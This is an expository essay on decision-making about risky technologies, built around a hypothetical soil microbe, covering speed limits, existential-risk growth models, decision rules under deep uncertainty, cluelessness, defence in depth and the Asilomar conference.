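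According to the formula, dangerous sectors should wait longer to adopt a technology that grows faster, because the damage grows as fast as the technology does. The term 1/(ρ − g_N), which gives the weight of all future damage, rises from 71 to 500 when growth rises from 2.6% to 3.8%. Delay also matters less, because more of the benefit lies in the distant future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth shortens the wait instead. The faster technology should get its first users after about 9 years rather than 18, because it soon becomes well worth using where it can do little harm. The exact figures are unreliable, since the weight of 500 depends on a gap of just 0.2 percentage points between ρ and g_N, and nobody knows either rate precisely.

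Companies left to themselves will adopt a new technology too early, because they count only the harm they would suffer. The most dangerous sectors may also adopt it before safer ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If that is too difficult, a government can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until enough years have passed without a disaster.

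In the model, people learn equally fast however many sectors use the technology. This assumption is reasonable if researchers can discover misuse without widespread adoption. It is a bad assumption for the microbe, because twenty years without problems are no evidence of safety if nobody has planted it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both ways of learning. People learn by doing, because wider use reveals more of what a technology does, and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. Expanding use is risky because nobody can reduce the scale afterwards, while waiting delays the benefits. The technology is either good or bad, and the further it spreads, the more society gains or loses. A firm decides how fast to expand. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more than society does from success or suffers less from failure. The regulator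 does not know what the firm has learned and may not know exactly what the firm wants.

The proposed solution is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how far she would expand the technology by each date if she controlled it and had only her own information, and forbids the firm to go further. She adjusts this cap as evidence comes in, and the firm can do as it likes below it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that no rule gives a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the firm might know or want. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than letting the regulator decide, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit always does at least this well. The firm is keener to gamble than society is, so any reason strong enough to keep it below the cap, such as bad news or a wish to keep its options open, is good enough for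 society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also proved that, if there are finitely many possible scales, then of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace later. The results still hold if slower expansion also gives people time to develop remedies.

The "worst case" in this guarantee concerns the firm, so the technology could still turn out to be harmful. The regulator has to start with an estimate of the probability that the technology is harmful, and if her estimate is too low, the cap will be too high. Parties who disagree about the probability will also disagree about the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be, who should decide, or how anyone would enforce them.

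A speed limit on deployment would suit the strain that needs a rare chemical. The regulator could allow a hundred fields in the first year and, if the native fungi were still healthy, a thousand in the third. A speed limit would not work for the example microbe because it spreads by itself, so the only limit anyone could enforce is a complete ban on releasing it.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

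The value of waiting depends partly on what people would lose by never going ahead. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, left out learning and asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, people choose how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. People should run it for another year as long as

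annual risk × value of a year of life < annual growth

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about six, because people's choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000, and consumption per person is around $40,000. At a 1% annual risk, the cost of another year is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should start. At a 2% risk, the cost is 12%, and they should never start.

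As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop when it reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal:

| Risk aversion | Annual risk | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
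| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

With risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, so people would accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. Above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, and even infinite wealth would not justify much risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar divide in a model where the risk of extinction builds up as consumption grows. People should tolerate very little risk if their risk aversion is above 1, however fast the growth, but much more if it is 1 or below.

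Jones admits that he made up the 1% and 2% figures. Doubling the annual risk changes the answer from 40 years of use to none, so the model is more useful for understanding why people disagree than for deciding what to do. He points out that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and should be more willing to take risks. A hungry farmer and a well-fed conservationist could therefore accept the same forecast for the microbe and still want opposite decisions.

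He also found an important exception to his cautious results. If a new technology makes people live longer, the added years can offset the risk to life, and their value does not fade as people get richer. People might then reasonably accept a large risk. This exception applies much more plausibly to a microbe that prevents famine than to one that makes bread cheaper.

The model leaves out the option of waiting. It assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that people who refuse the technology never get its benefits. Someone who would accept a one in three chance of extinction under those assumptions might well refuse it if twenty years of research could halve the risk. The 33% in the table is therefore too high a limit for any choice that people can put off.

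### When delay is the greater danger

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If people starve while the company tests its microbe, releasing it later will not bring them back. In the two-period example, waiting was better by only 1, so if famine during the wait caused a loss of more than 1, immediate release would be better.

Whether the company should wait depends on how likely the microbe is to cause a worldwide collapse. As a rough example, suppose the microbe would prevent a million deaths from hunger every year, and a five-year trial would halve the chance of a collapse. Five million people would die of hunger because of the delay. If the chance of collapse was 2% and a collapse would kill 90% of today's eight billion people, the trial would save 72 million lives on average, so the company should wait. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, the trial would save only 360,000, and waiting would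 do much more harm than good. At about 1 in 720, the trial would save as many lives as the delay would lose. That counts only people alive today, and anyone who also cares about later generations should accept the delay even when the risk is lower than that.

A broader objection to waiting is that the world is already dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make this argument against stagnation. Whether faster growth would help depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from introducing it.

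*State risk* is a risk per year that lasts as long as people stay at a certain level of technology, such as the risk of war while countries have nuclear weapons. If people spend T₁ years at a level with annual risk h₁, then T₂ years at a level with annual risk h₂, and so on, the survival formula for a constant risk becomes

P(survival) = e^(−X), where X = h₁T₁ + h₂T₂ + …

Suppose civilisation faces a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe for 50 years, then a 0.3% annual risk for another 50, before it becomes safe. Its chance of surviving is 82%. If it developed twice as fast, it would spend half as long at each level of risk, and its chance would rise to 90%. If it paused for an extra century at the first level, its chance would fall to 74%, and if it stayed there for ever, catastrophe would eventually be certain. People living through the faster development would see the annual risk rise sooner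 and might think it reckless, even though it reduced the total risk.

*Transition risk* is the one-off risk of taking a step, such as testing the first atomic bomb. If two steps each carry a 5% risk, the chance of surviving both is about 90%, whether people take them within one year or a hundred. People can avoid the risk by refusing to take a step, but delay helps only if they use the time to make the step safer. Moving faster adds risk if steps are more dangerous when taken at the same time than one after another, perhaps because the same inspectors have to watch all of them.

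Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the case for speed with a simulation in which the annual risk of existential catastrophe is now about 0.1%. It rises for another 25 years or so and then falls, as in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model. Civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises this by a modest 0.7 percentage points or so. If the jump also brought a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, it would leave people worse off.

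In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on the paper for business readers, took this to mean that people should exercise caution by directing growth, not by slowing it. That goes too far, because in a passage the essay quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk and that faster growth can raise it.

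The case for speed also depends on several assumptions, including that the danger eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. In the simulation's underlying model, the danger falls this way only if risk aversion is above 1. Growth would therefore eventually make safe the same people who should refuse most of Jones's gambles.

Safety measures must also keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which they improve at the same rate however fast technology advances. Speeding up technology then reduces a fair chance of survival to zero. Treaties and inspection agencies may well be like this, since faster engineering does not make negotiators work faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies, because growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation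 sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from the same tendency of richer societies to choose safety. It argues that if people will come to care more about survival and less about growth, safety may already deserve more attention than speeding up the economy.

A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* argued that if the risk is low today and would become very high before it fell, people might do better to stop where they are. At a risk of 0.01% a year, a civilisation that stopped would last 10,000 years on average. If going on meant a 50% chance of destruction followed by the same 0.01% annual risk, it would last only about 5,000. Going on makes sense if the period after the danger would be much safer than the present, which Thorstad also doubted in discussing the time of perils. The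 commenter added that people can spend more on safety without changing how fast the economy grows.

By a fairly simple test, delaying a single technology for another year is worthwhile if the delay lowers the risk of introducing it by more than the risk it would have removed that year. Suppose a new vaccine system would end a pandemic risk of 0.1% a year, but introducing it today carries a one-off risk of 5%. Five years of testing that cut the one-off risk to 1% would lower it by 4 percentage points, while the delay would add about 0.5 points of pandemic risk. A further 20 years that cut the one-off risk from 1% to 0.5% would lower it by half a point but add about 2 points of pandemic risk, so people should introduce the system after the first five years.

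The microbe would not prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so those dangers would be the same whether the company released it this year or in ten years. The argument that growth shortens a dangerous period therefore gives the company hardly any reason to skip the greenhouse trial. Hunger is a much better reason to hurry, but governments could reduce the harm from waiting by sending grain to places with poor soil while the trial runs.

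## Choosing when nobody can agree on the probabilities

Every calculation about waiting used an estimate of the chance that the microbe is harmful, but the company's ecologists might never agree on one. After the greenhouse trial, one might put the chance of ruined soil at 1% and another at 5%, and neither could prove the other wrong. Someone would still have to decide what to do. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices, and these rules lead to different decisions about the microbe.

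### Three options for the microbe

Suppose the company can choose a full release, a staged release or no release. In a full release, it sells the microbe everywhere at once. In a staged release, farmers first plant the strain that needs a rare chemical, and the company sells the real microbe only if their fields stay healthy. The microbe may be benign, harmful in ways that farmers can manage, or ruinous. The payoffs below are invented and measure how much better or worse off people would be than with no release.

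| Option | Benign | Manageable harm | Ruin | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected value, 1% chance of ruin | Expected value, 5% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 20 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 73.8 | 33 |
| Staged release | 80 | 40 | −60 | −60 | 60 | 71 | 67 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Under *maximin*, people choose the option whose worst possible payoff is least bad. Here they would choose no release, because either of the other two options could leave people worse off.

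*Regret* is the difference between the value of an option and the value of the best option in the same circumstances. If the microbe is benign, not releasing it yields 0 and full release would have yielded 100, so the regret of not releasing it is 100. Under *minimax regret*, people choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is staged release.

To find an option's expected value, people multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results. Suppose both ecologists think the microbe has an 80% chance of being benign. The first gives manageable harm 19% and ruin 1%, so

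Full release: 0.80 × 100 + 0.19 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 73.8

Staged release: 0.80 × 80 + 0.19 × 40 − 0.01 × 60 = 71

The second ecologist puts the chance of manageable harm at 15% and of ruin at 5%, which makes staged release better by 67 to 33. The two options are equally good when the chance of ruin is about 1.3%. The ecologists therefore only need to agree on whether the chance of ruin is above or below 1.3%.

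### Expected value and tiny chances of vast outcomes

Unlike maximin and minimax regret, expected value takes account of every outcome and how likely it is. The philosopher John Broome defends using it even when the evidence does not settle the probabilities. On climate policy, he advises keeping to expected value because it is well founded, and doing "your best with probabilities and values" (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad 2022, *Tough enough?*).

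The best choice on one reasonable guess may be terrible on another. If the first ecologist is right, the company gains 2.8 by choosing full release over staged release. If the second is right, the same choice loses 34. The company would have to be more than 92% confident in the first ecologist before full release became the better choice.

A tiny chance of a vast outcome creates a stranger problem. Suppose an adviser says that full release has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of eventually leading people to settle the galaxy, and that this would be worth 10²⁰ on the scale in the table. This adds 100,000 to the expected value of full release, so a company maximizing expected value should go ahead even if it is certain that the microbe will otherwise ruin the soil. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. A second adviser could tell an equally vague story in which the release leads to extinction, and the decision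 would then depend on which of two tiny probabilities was larger.

Fanaticism is hard to avoid. Most people would call it an improvement to swap a guaranteed benefit for a 99.9% chance of one ten times as large. They would say the same of another swap that made the benefit ten times larger again and cut its probability by a thousandth of its current value. After 10,000 such swaps, the chance of getting anything is only about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which swap was a mistake, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

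One response is to ignore very small probabilities, but small risks add up across decisions. A regulator who ignored each of them could approve enough products to make a disaster likely. Another response is to put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, but that leads to the difficulties Moorhouse and MacAskill found in bounded views.

In practice, the company can ask where a probability came from. The ecologists can point to experiments that bear on their estimates of 1% and 5%, and revise them as new results arrive. No experiment could distinguish the adviser's 1 in 10¹⁵ from 1 in 10²⁵, although the company's choice would depend on which is right. This is a good reason not to base a real decision on such numbers, though it does not refute fanaticism as a theory.

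### Precaution

Maximin needs no probabilities and guarantees a minimum payoff. Its main fault is that it considers only the worst payoff for each option. If staged release could lose 1 in the worst case instead of 60, the company would still have to refuse it and give up a probable benefit of 80.

The answer also depends on which dangers people include, even when nothing about the microbe changes. Suppose there is a fourth possibility, a drought in which the microbe would prevent a famine. The payoffs in that case would be −1,500 for no release, −500 for staged release and 0 for full release. The worst payoff from releasing nothing is now −1,500, so maximin favours staged release.

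The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid people to do anything that might cause serious harm until they have shown it is safe. He argues that these versions forbid every option, including doing nothing. Jonas's rule had the same problem with the microbe, since both releasing it and refusing to release it could end in disaster. People think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some dangers, such as a new microbe, and overlook others, such as hunger in places that have always been hungry.

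The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied by limiting precaution to cases where maximin is reasonable. He took three conditions from John Rawls and added a fourth:

- People have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have.
- They care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

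The fourth condition would rule out the advisers' stories about the galaxy. The second condition matters most for the microbe. A payoff of 80 might matter little to a country with full granaries but would matter a great deal to one with failing crops. The third condition counts much more against full release than against staged release, since people could probably live with a loss of 60. Gardiner's conditions therefore give the company a good reason to reject full release, but they support not releasing the microbe at all only where people can do without the extra food.

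### How much evidence a large danger needs

People have to decide which dangers to investigate before they can compare policies. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price proposed that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If an inquiry costs c and would prevent a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss exceeds c/L. An inquiry that costs 1 is therefore worthwhile if it would prevent a loss of 1,000 whose chance exceeds 1 in 1,000, or a loss of 1 million whose chance exceeds 1 in 1 million.

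The best defence of the rule is that people already use it where one kind of error is much worse than the other. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have had, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

The *Challenger* disaster shows what can happen when engineers have to prove that a launch is unsafe, instead of managers having to prove that it is safe. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued for hours that the weather was too cold for the rubber seals. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure,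 while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers' figure was right, the harm from waiting for warmer weather was small compared with the risk of launching.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price argued that people need to be far more certain to dismiss such a danger than to investigate it, and that the editors could not have been certain enough. He did not claim that AI would cause a doomsday. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he put at about one in 10 million flights. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion people would still mean 800 expected deaths. It is unclear whether the limit should apply to each year, each company or each new AI.

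The rule's main fault is that anyone can make it easier to satisfy by describing a bigger disaster, which brings back the problem of fanaticism. Price's advice to listen to relevant experts helps, but he acknowledges that leading AI researchers disagree. The rule is also easy to apply too broadly. It gives the company a reason to take a 1% chance of ruin seriously and pay for a greenhouse trial, but it does not settle whether to release the microbe afterwards.

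### Searching for the ways a policy could fail

Instead of arguing about which forecast is right, people can look for a policy that does fairly well under all of them. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe a way to do this with computers. They worked at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and called their method *robust decision making*. It has six steps:

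1. The people involved list the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties they cannot control, the ways they would measure success, and how they think these are connected.
2. A computer model produces hundreds to millions of scenarios, each of which combines one policy with one possible future.
3. The computer calculates each policy's regret in each future.
4. Analysts choose a promising policy and search for futures in which its regret is large.
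5. They work out why it fails there, revise it or design another, and search again.
6. When they can find no better policy, they describe the futures in which the best one still fails, and ask how likely those would have to be to change the choice.

For policy j in future f, judged by measure m, the regret is

Regret(j, f, m) = best performance of any policy in f − performance of j in f

where the same measure m applies to both. A policy is robust if its regret is small across many futures and by the measures that different people care about. Probabilities return only in the last step, when people can see which ones matter. The 1.3% figure for the microbe is a small example.

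Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. They used four measures of human welfare. Each covered either rich countries or the whole world, and either included or left out the environment. One policy, Slight Speed-Up, made pollution per unit of output fall one percentage point a year faster than it otherwise would. It did well in nearly all of the 121 futures they displayed when the measure covered only rich countries and left out the environment. When the measure covered the whole world and included the environment, the policy failed badly in futures where the economy grew faster than technology became cleaner.

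They tried 16 such fixed policies, and every one failed badly by at least one measure in a wide range of futures. The mild policies did too little when pollution was dangerous, and the strict ones wasted money when the problem would largely have gone away without them. Yet Slight Speed-Up did well by all four measures in three futures modelled on a well-known set of scenarios, so anyone who had tested it only on those three would have thought it robust. The table for the microbe also has only three possible worlds, so the company should not rely on it for a real decision.

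The next policy, No Increase, required governments to do whatever was necessary from 2010 to keep pollution per unit of output from rising. It did much better, but the computer found a future in which cleaner technology was about ten times as expensive in poor countries as it had been historically, and meeting the target wrecked their economies. The analysts then designed Safety Valve, which relaxed the target whenever meeting it cost more than 1% of output. This did better still, though it failed in a future where pollution caused repeated epidemics that the policy did too little to stop.

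The study was a demonstration with a simple model, and Lempert and colleagues offered no policy advice. In Safety Valve's worst case, future leaders in poor countries cared nothing about human health. The analysts could have removed that future as absurd, but they pointed out that perverse things do sometimes happen. Deciding which futures are plausible enough to keep is the weakest part of the method, because it is itself a rough judgement of probability. Lempert and colleagues recommended including doubtful futures, because leaving out an important one is a worse mistake than testing against an impossible one. When people cannot agree on that judgement, the search in steps 4 and 5 still helps them see exactly which futures they are arguing about.

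### Doing well enough in most cases

Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best alternative. The case for using it is that people will later compare what they did with what they could have done, but it can mislead them about catastrophes. By the measure that covered the whole world and the environment, No Increase scored −7 in the future where its regret was largest, and the best alternative scored 6, so its regret was 13. In the future where Safety Valve's regret was largest, it scored −10 and the best alternative scored −2, so its regret was only 8. Safety Valve left people worse off but had the smaller regret, because no policy in the model would have done well in that future.

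Regret also depends on which other options are available. Suppose the company could keep the microbe sealed in a laboratory and try to turn it into a weedkiller. The weedkiller would gain 50 if the microbe was ruinous to soil and lose 20 otherwise. The largest regret for staged release would rise from 60 to 110, because in the ruinous case it would lose 60 when the weedkiller would have gained 50. The largest regret for no release would stay at 100, and for the weedkiller it would be 120. Minimax regret would now favour no release instead of staged release, merely because of an added option that the company would not choose.

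A different approach is to aim for a good enough result in as many cases as possible. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this *robust satisficing* and propose it as a standard of rational choice when people do not know the probabilities. Lempert and colleagues recommend something similar but usually define "good enough" as low regret, meaning the result is close to the best that was possible in that case. Mogensen and Thorstad give a qualified defence of robust satisficing but think "good enough" should mean meeting a fixed threshold. They argue that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

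They compare the rule to voting, with each probability estimate that fits the evidence as a voter. Suppose the chance that the microbe is benign is 80%, and the ecologists can only put the chance of ruin between zero and 3%. If every estimate in that range votes for the option with the highest expected value, full release gets about 43% of the votes and staged release 57%. But suppose the company splits staged release into two nearly identical plans, one slightly better at low risks and the other at high risks. Each might get about 28% of the votes, so full release would win.

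Mogensen and Thorstad think a trivial change like this should not affect the decision. It does not if each estimate votes for every option whose expected value is above a fixed threshold, because the two staged plans no longer compete for votes. But someone has to choose the threshold, and the choice can decide the result:

| Expected value that counts as good enough | Votes for full release | Votes for staged release | Winner |
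|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| 60 | 78% | 100% | Staged release |
| 70 | 46% | 67% | Staged release |
| 75 | 29% | 0% | Full release |

A company that set its threshold too high would end up with the riskiest option. The threshold should therefore reflect something people need, such as enough food to prevent a famine, and they should set it before they see the votes.

A deeper worry is that the rule uses the probabilities it was supposed to avoid. To say that an option is good enough on 78% of the estimates, people have to give the estimates weights. If the weights mean that every chance of ruin from zero to 3% is equally likely to be correct, they imply a single chance of 1.5%, which the company could use to calculate expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that no estimate in the range has to be the correct one. When evidence is vague, the right opinion may be equally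 vague, and the weights then measure only how much of the range supports an option. They admit that this reply fails when people count possible worlds instead of estimates, because exactly one of those worlds is real. They also say that other voting methods, with no threshold, might be better.

### Whether cluelessness defeats planning

The payoffs in the table cover harvests and soils, perhaps for a few decades. But a release would also affect who is born and what they do, for as long as civilisation lasts. The table may be little help if these later effects are much larger than the effects on harvests and soils, and people have no good reason to think they would be better or worse than the later effects of doing something else. This problem is called *cluelessness*.

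In *Cluelessness*, Greaves separates a simple form of the problem from a complex one. Her example of the simple form is helping an old lady across the road. The small delay this causes affects other people's journeys, and eventually which children are conceived, what those children do, and who their descendants are. These effects do not fade over time, and they are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. If an act has a million independent effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of value, the total will be about 800 units from zero on average.

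Helping an old lady across the road could lead to a murderous dictator, but we have no more reason to expect that than to expect the same from leaving her at the kerb. The two possibilities are equally likely as far as anyone can tell, so they cancel when people calculate expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and concludes that it is harmless. Her conclusion depends on a limited form of the *principle of indifference*, under which people give equal probability to possibilities when their evidence favours none of them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

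The complex form arises when people have real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Its evaluators count the children whose lives it saves, but saving them also changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign aid may also make governments less likely to build good health services themselves. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

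The microbe raises similar questions. Cheaper food might lead to larger populations, which could mean more scientists working on safety or more pressure on land. Suppose reasonable estimates of these long-run effects range from −1,000 to +1,000. Adding the staged release's expected value of 71 gives a range of −929 to +1,071, so the company cannot say whether releasing the microbe is better than releasing nothing.

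Comparing one way of releasing the microbe with another may still be possible. If the microbe is benign, full and staged release both lead to cheaper food, a few years apart, so they share most of the uncertain effects on population. The main difference is how much damage a harmful microbe would do before anyone could stop it. Cluelessness is therefore a greater problem for deciding whether to pursue a technology than for deciding how carefully to introduce it.

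How directly an effect follows from its cause also matters. Simon Friederich applies the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes to Greaves's problem. A cause is insensitive if its effect would still have followed in somewhat different circumstances. For example, a microbe that kills the fungi that crops depend on would reduce harvests whoever was in government and whatever bread cost. Cheap bread could also change an election that then prevents a war in 2150, but that would depend on many details, so the cause is sensitive. A plan to contain the microbe relies on an insensitive cause, while a plan to release it to prevent the war relies on a sensitive one.

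Greaves was unsure how deep the problem goes. People choose careers, have children and go to war with good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and most don't see this as a reason not to act. According to Friederich, her response is to look for projects that aim at the long-term future from the start. This would help only if the long-run effects of such projects were easier to predict than those of bed nets.

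In a series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that our evidence about the future is so poor that our estimates of an act's total impact should be severely indeterminate, whether we calculate them or guess informally. We could not then use them to determine which acts do more good overall. His argument challenges even the assumption that preventing extinction is good. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, the notice for a 2026 essay contest, said that the argument had received little public response and no definitive critique.

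Some philosophers have looked for a way to act even if he is right. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In the *bottom-up* version, people set aside every individual for whom they cannot say which option is better, then add up the effects on everyone else. In the *top-down* version, they look for the largest groups for which they can say which option is better overall, and decide based on the effects on those groups.

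The bottom-up and top-down versions can disagree. Suppose a release would make a northern farmer 10 better off if the climate turned wet and 8 worse off if it turned dry. A southern farmer would be 8 worse off in a wet climate and 10 better off in a dry one, and a third farmer would be 1 worse off either way. The total gain is 1 whatever the climate does. If nobody can put odds on the climate, a bottom-up decision-maker sets aside the first two farmers, counts only the third farmer's loss, and rejects the release. A top-down decision-maker accepts the release because the total for all three farmers is certain. The bottom-up version therefore rejects an option that does more good in every possible case, which is a serious fault.

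Both versions can also produce circular rankings, in which A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Someone with such preferences might make a series of trades that each looked like an improvement and end up worse off. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural way of extending bracketing to a series of choices prevents this. The debate continues. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous entry in the contest, reports that DiGiovanni had earlier been sympathetic to this kind of response but had doubts about it.

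Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the distant future. That would weaken any plan justified mainly by the 10³⁰ or more lives that might follow, but a worldwide collapse would also kill people who are alive now. The five-year trial of the microbe would be worthwhile for their sake alone if the chance of a collapse was above about 1 in 720. People who are clueless about later generations lose only the reason to accept the delay when the risk is lower than that.

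Bracketing could also give people an excuse not to investigate. A company that never monitors the soil around its test fields will know very little about the microbe's slower effects, and it should not be able to ignore them for that reason. Before it sets an effect aside, it should have to show that it could not have learned more from a longer trial or a better survey.

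## Preparing in advance while keeping the plan open to correction

A company that chooses a staged release of its microbe still has to plan how to carry it out. Somebody has to build the greenhouse, inspect the first fields, store grain in case harvests fail, and decide which results would stop the sales. The company makes these plans before it has good evidence, so some of them will be wrong, and there has to be a way to change them.

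### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience preserves enough people and capacity for humanity to survive and rebuild. For the microbe, the greenhouse trial is prevention, inspecting the first fields and quickly treating damaged soil is response, and grain stores and sealed stocks of healthy soil provide resilience.

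A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so its probability is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes worldwide, and e is the chance that a worldwide catastrophe leads to extinction. To include collapses that people survive but never recover from, let e be the chance of no recovery. For the microbe, the earlier example had a 2% chance of a worldwide collapse and a 19% chance of no recovery after it. Suppose the 2% comes from a 10% chance that the microbe badly damages soil somewhere and a 20% chance that the damage then spreads across the world. The chance of permanent loss is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.19, or about 1 in 260.

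Halving any one of these numbers halves the total risk, to about 1 in 520. A cut of five percentage points has a larger effect on a smaller number. Lowering c from 10% to 5% halves the total risk, but lowering g from 20% to 15% reduces it by only a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise people to ask how many times they could halve each layer's failure rate with the money they have. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% and nobody can do much about it, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food.

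The first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest, which is a reason to spread a large budget over all three. Suppose halving a layer's failure rate costs $1 million the first time and $2 million the second. With $3 million, the company could halve one layer's rate twice, which would cut the total risk to a quarter, or halve all three rates once, which would cut it to an eighth.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call the microbe a latent risk, which many people help to create because the harm appears late, as with asbestos. It would also be a cascading risk, which grows through many moderate steps and so gives people several chances to stop it. The researchers recommend detecting such a risk early and having a plan that people can carry out quickly and that the disaster cannot disable. For example, people may be unable to read their instructions for a power cut if they keep them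 only on a computer. Similarly, if farmers refilled a grain store every year from fields containing the microbe, the store would last for only one bad harvest.

### When one cause weakens every layer

The deadliest accident in aviation history was a collision between two planes on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. Planes normally taxi and take off on separate routes there, but a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so much traffic to Tenerife that parked planes blocked the taxiway. The attack had removed a safety measure unrelated to terrorism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors. A regional war can be a risk factor even if it never spreads, because it makes international cooperation harder.

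Suppose that each layer normally fails 10% of the time, but that there is a 5% chance of a major war, during which each fails 60% of the time. The chance that all three fail is

0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.012

or about 1 in 85, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the war. Someone who measured each layer separately would find an average failure rate of 12.5%, multiply the three averages, and get 1 in 512, a sixth of the true risk.

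The halving rule still works here if an improvement halves a layer's failure rate in both peace and war. But if better greenhouse inspections halve that rate only in peacetime, because the inspectors would be called up in a war, the total risk falls by just 4%. Halving the chance of war would cut the total risk by 46%. Improvements to one layer can also weaken another. If a virus that kills the microbe halves the chance that damage spreads, but regulators trust the virus so much that they become twice as likely to approve a harmful release, the total risk stays the same.

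Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, have a similar worry about simple technical remedies. They treat risk as the product of a hazard and people's vulnerability and exposure to it. Politicians who adopt an easy measure against the hazard may feel they have dealt with the danger and neglect the slower, more expensive work of reducing vulnerability and exposure. A country that bought the virus, for instance, might still grow nearly all its food from one kind of crop.

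### Asilomar

The best-known case of scientists planning ahead began in 1971, when the biochemist Paul Berg intended to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment and never carried it out. In 1973, other researchers found an easy way to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

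In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. About 150 people, mostly biologists, met the following February at Asilomar in California to decide how to proceed. They had almost no data on the danger. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk, and that laboratories should put off the most dangerous experiments. They wanted laboratories to use both sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made detailed rules a condition of its grants.

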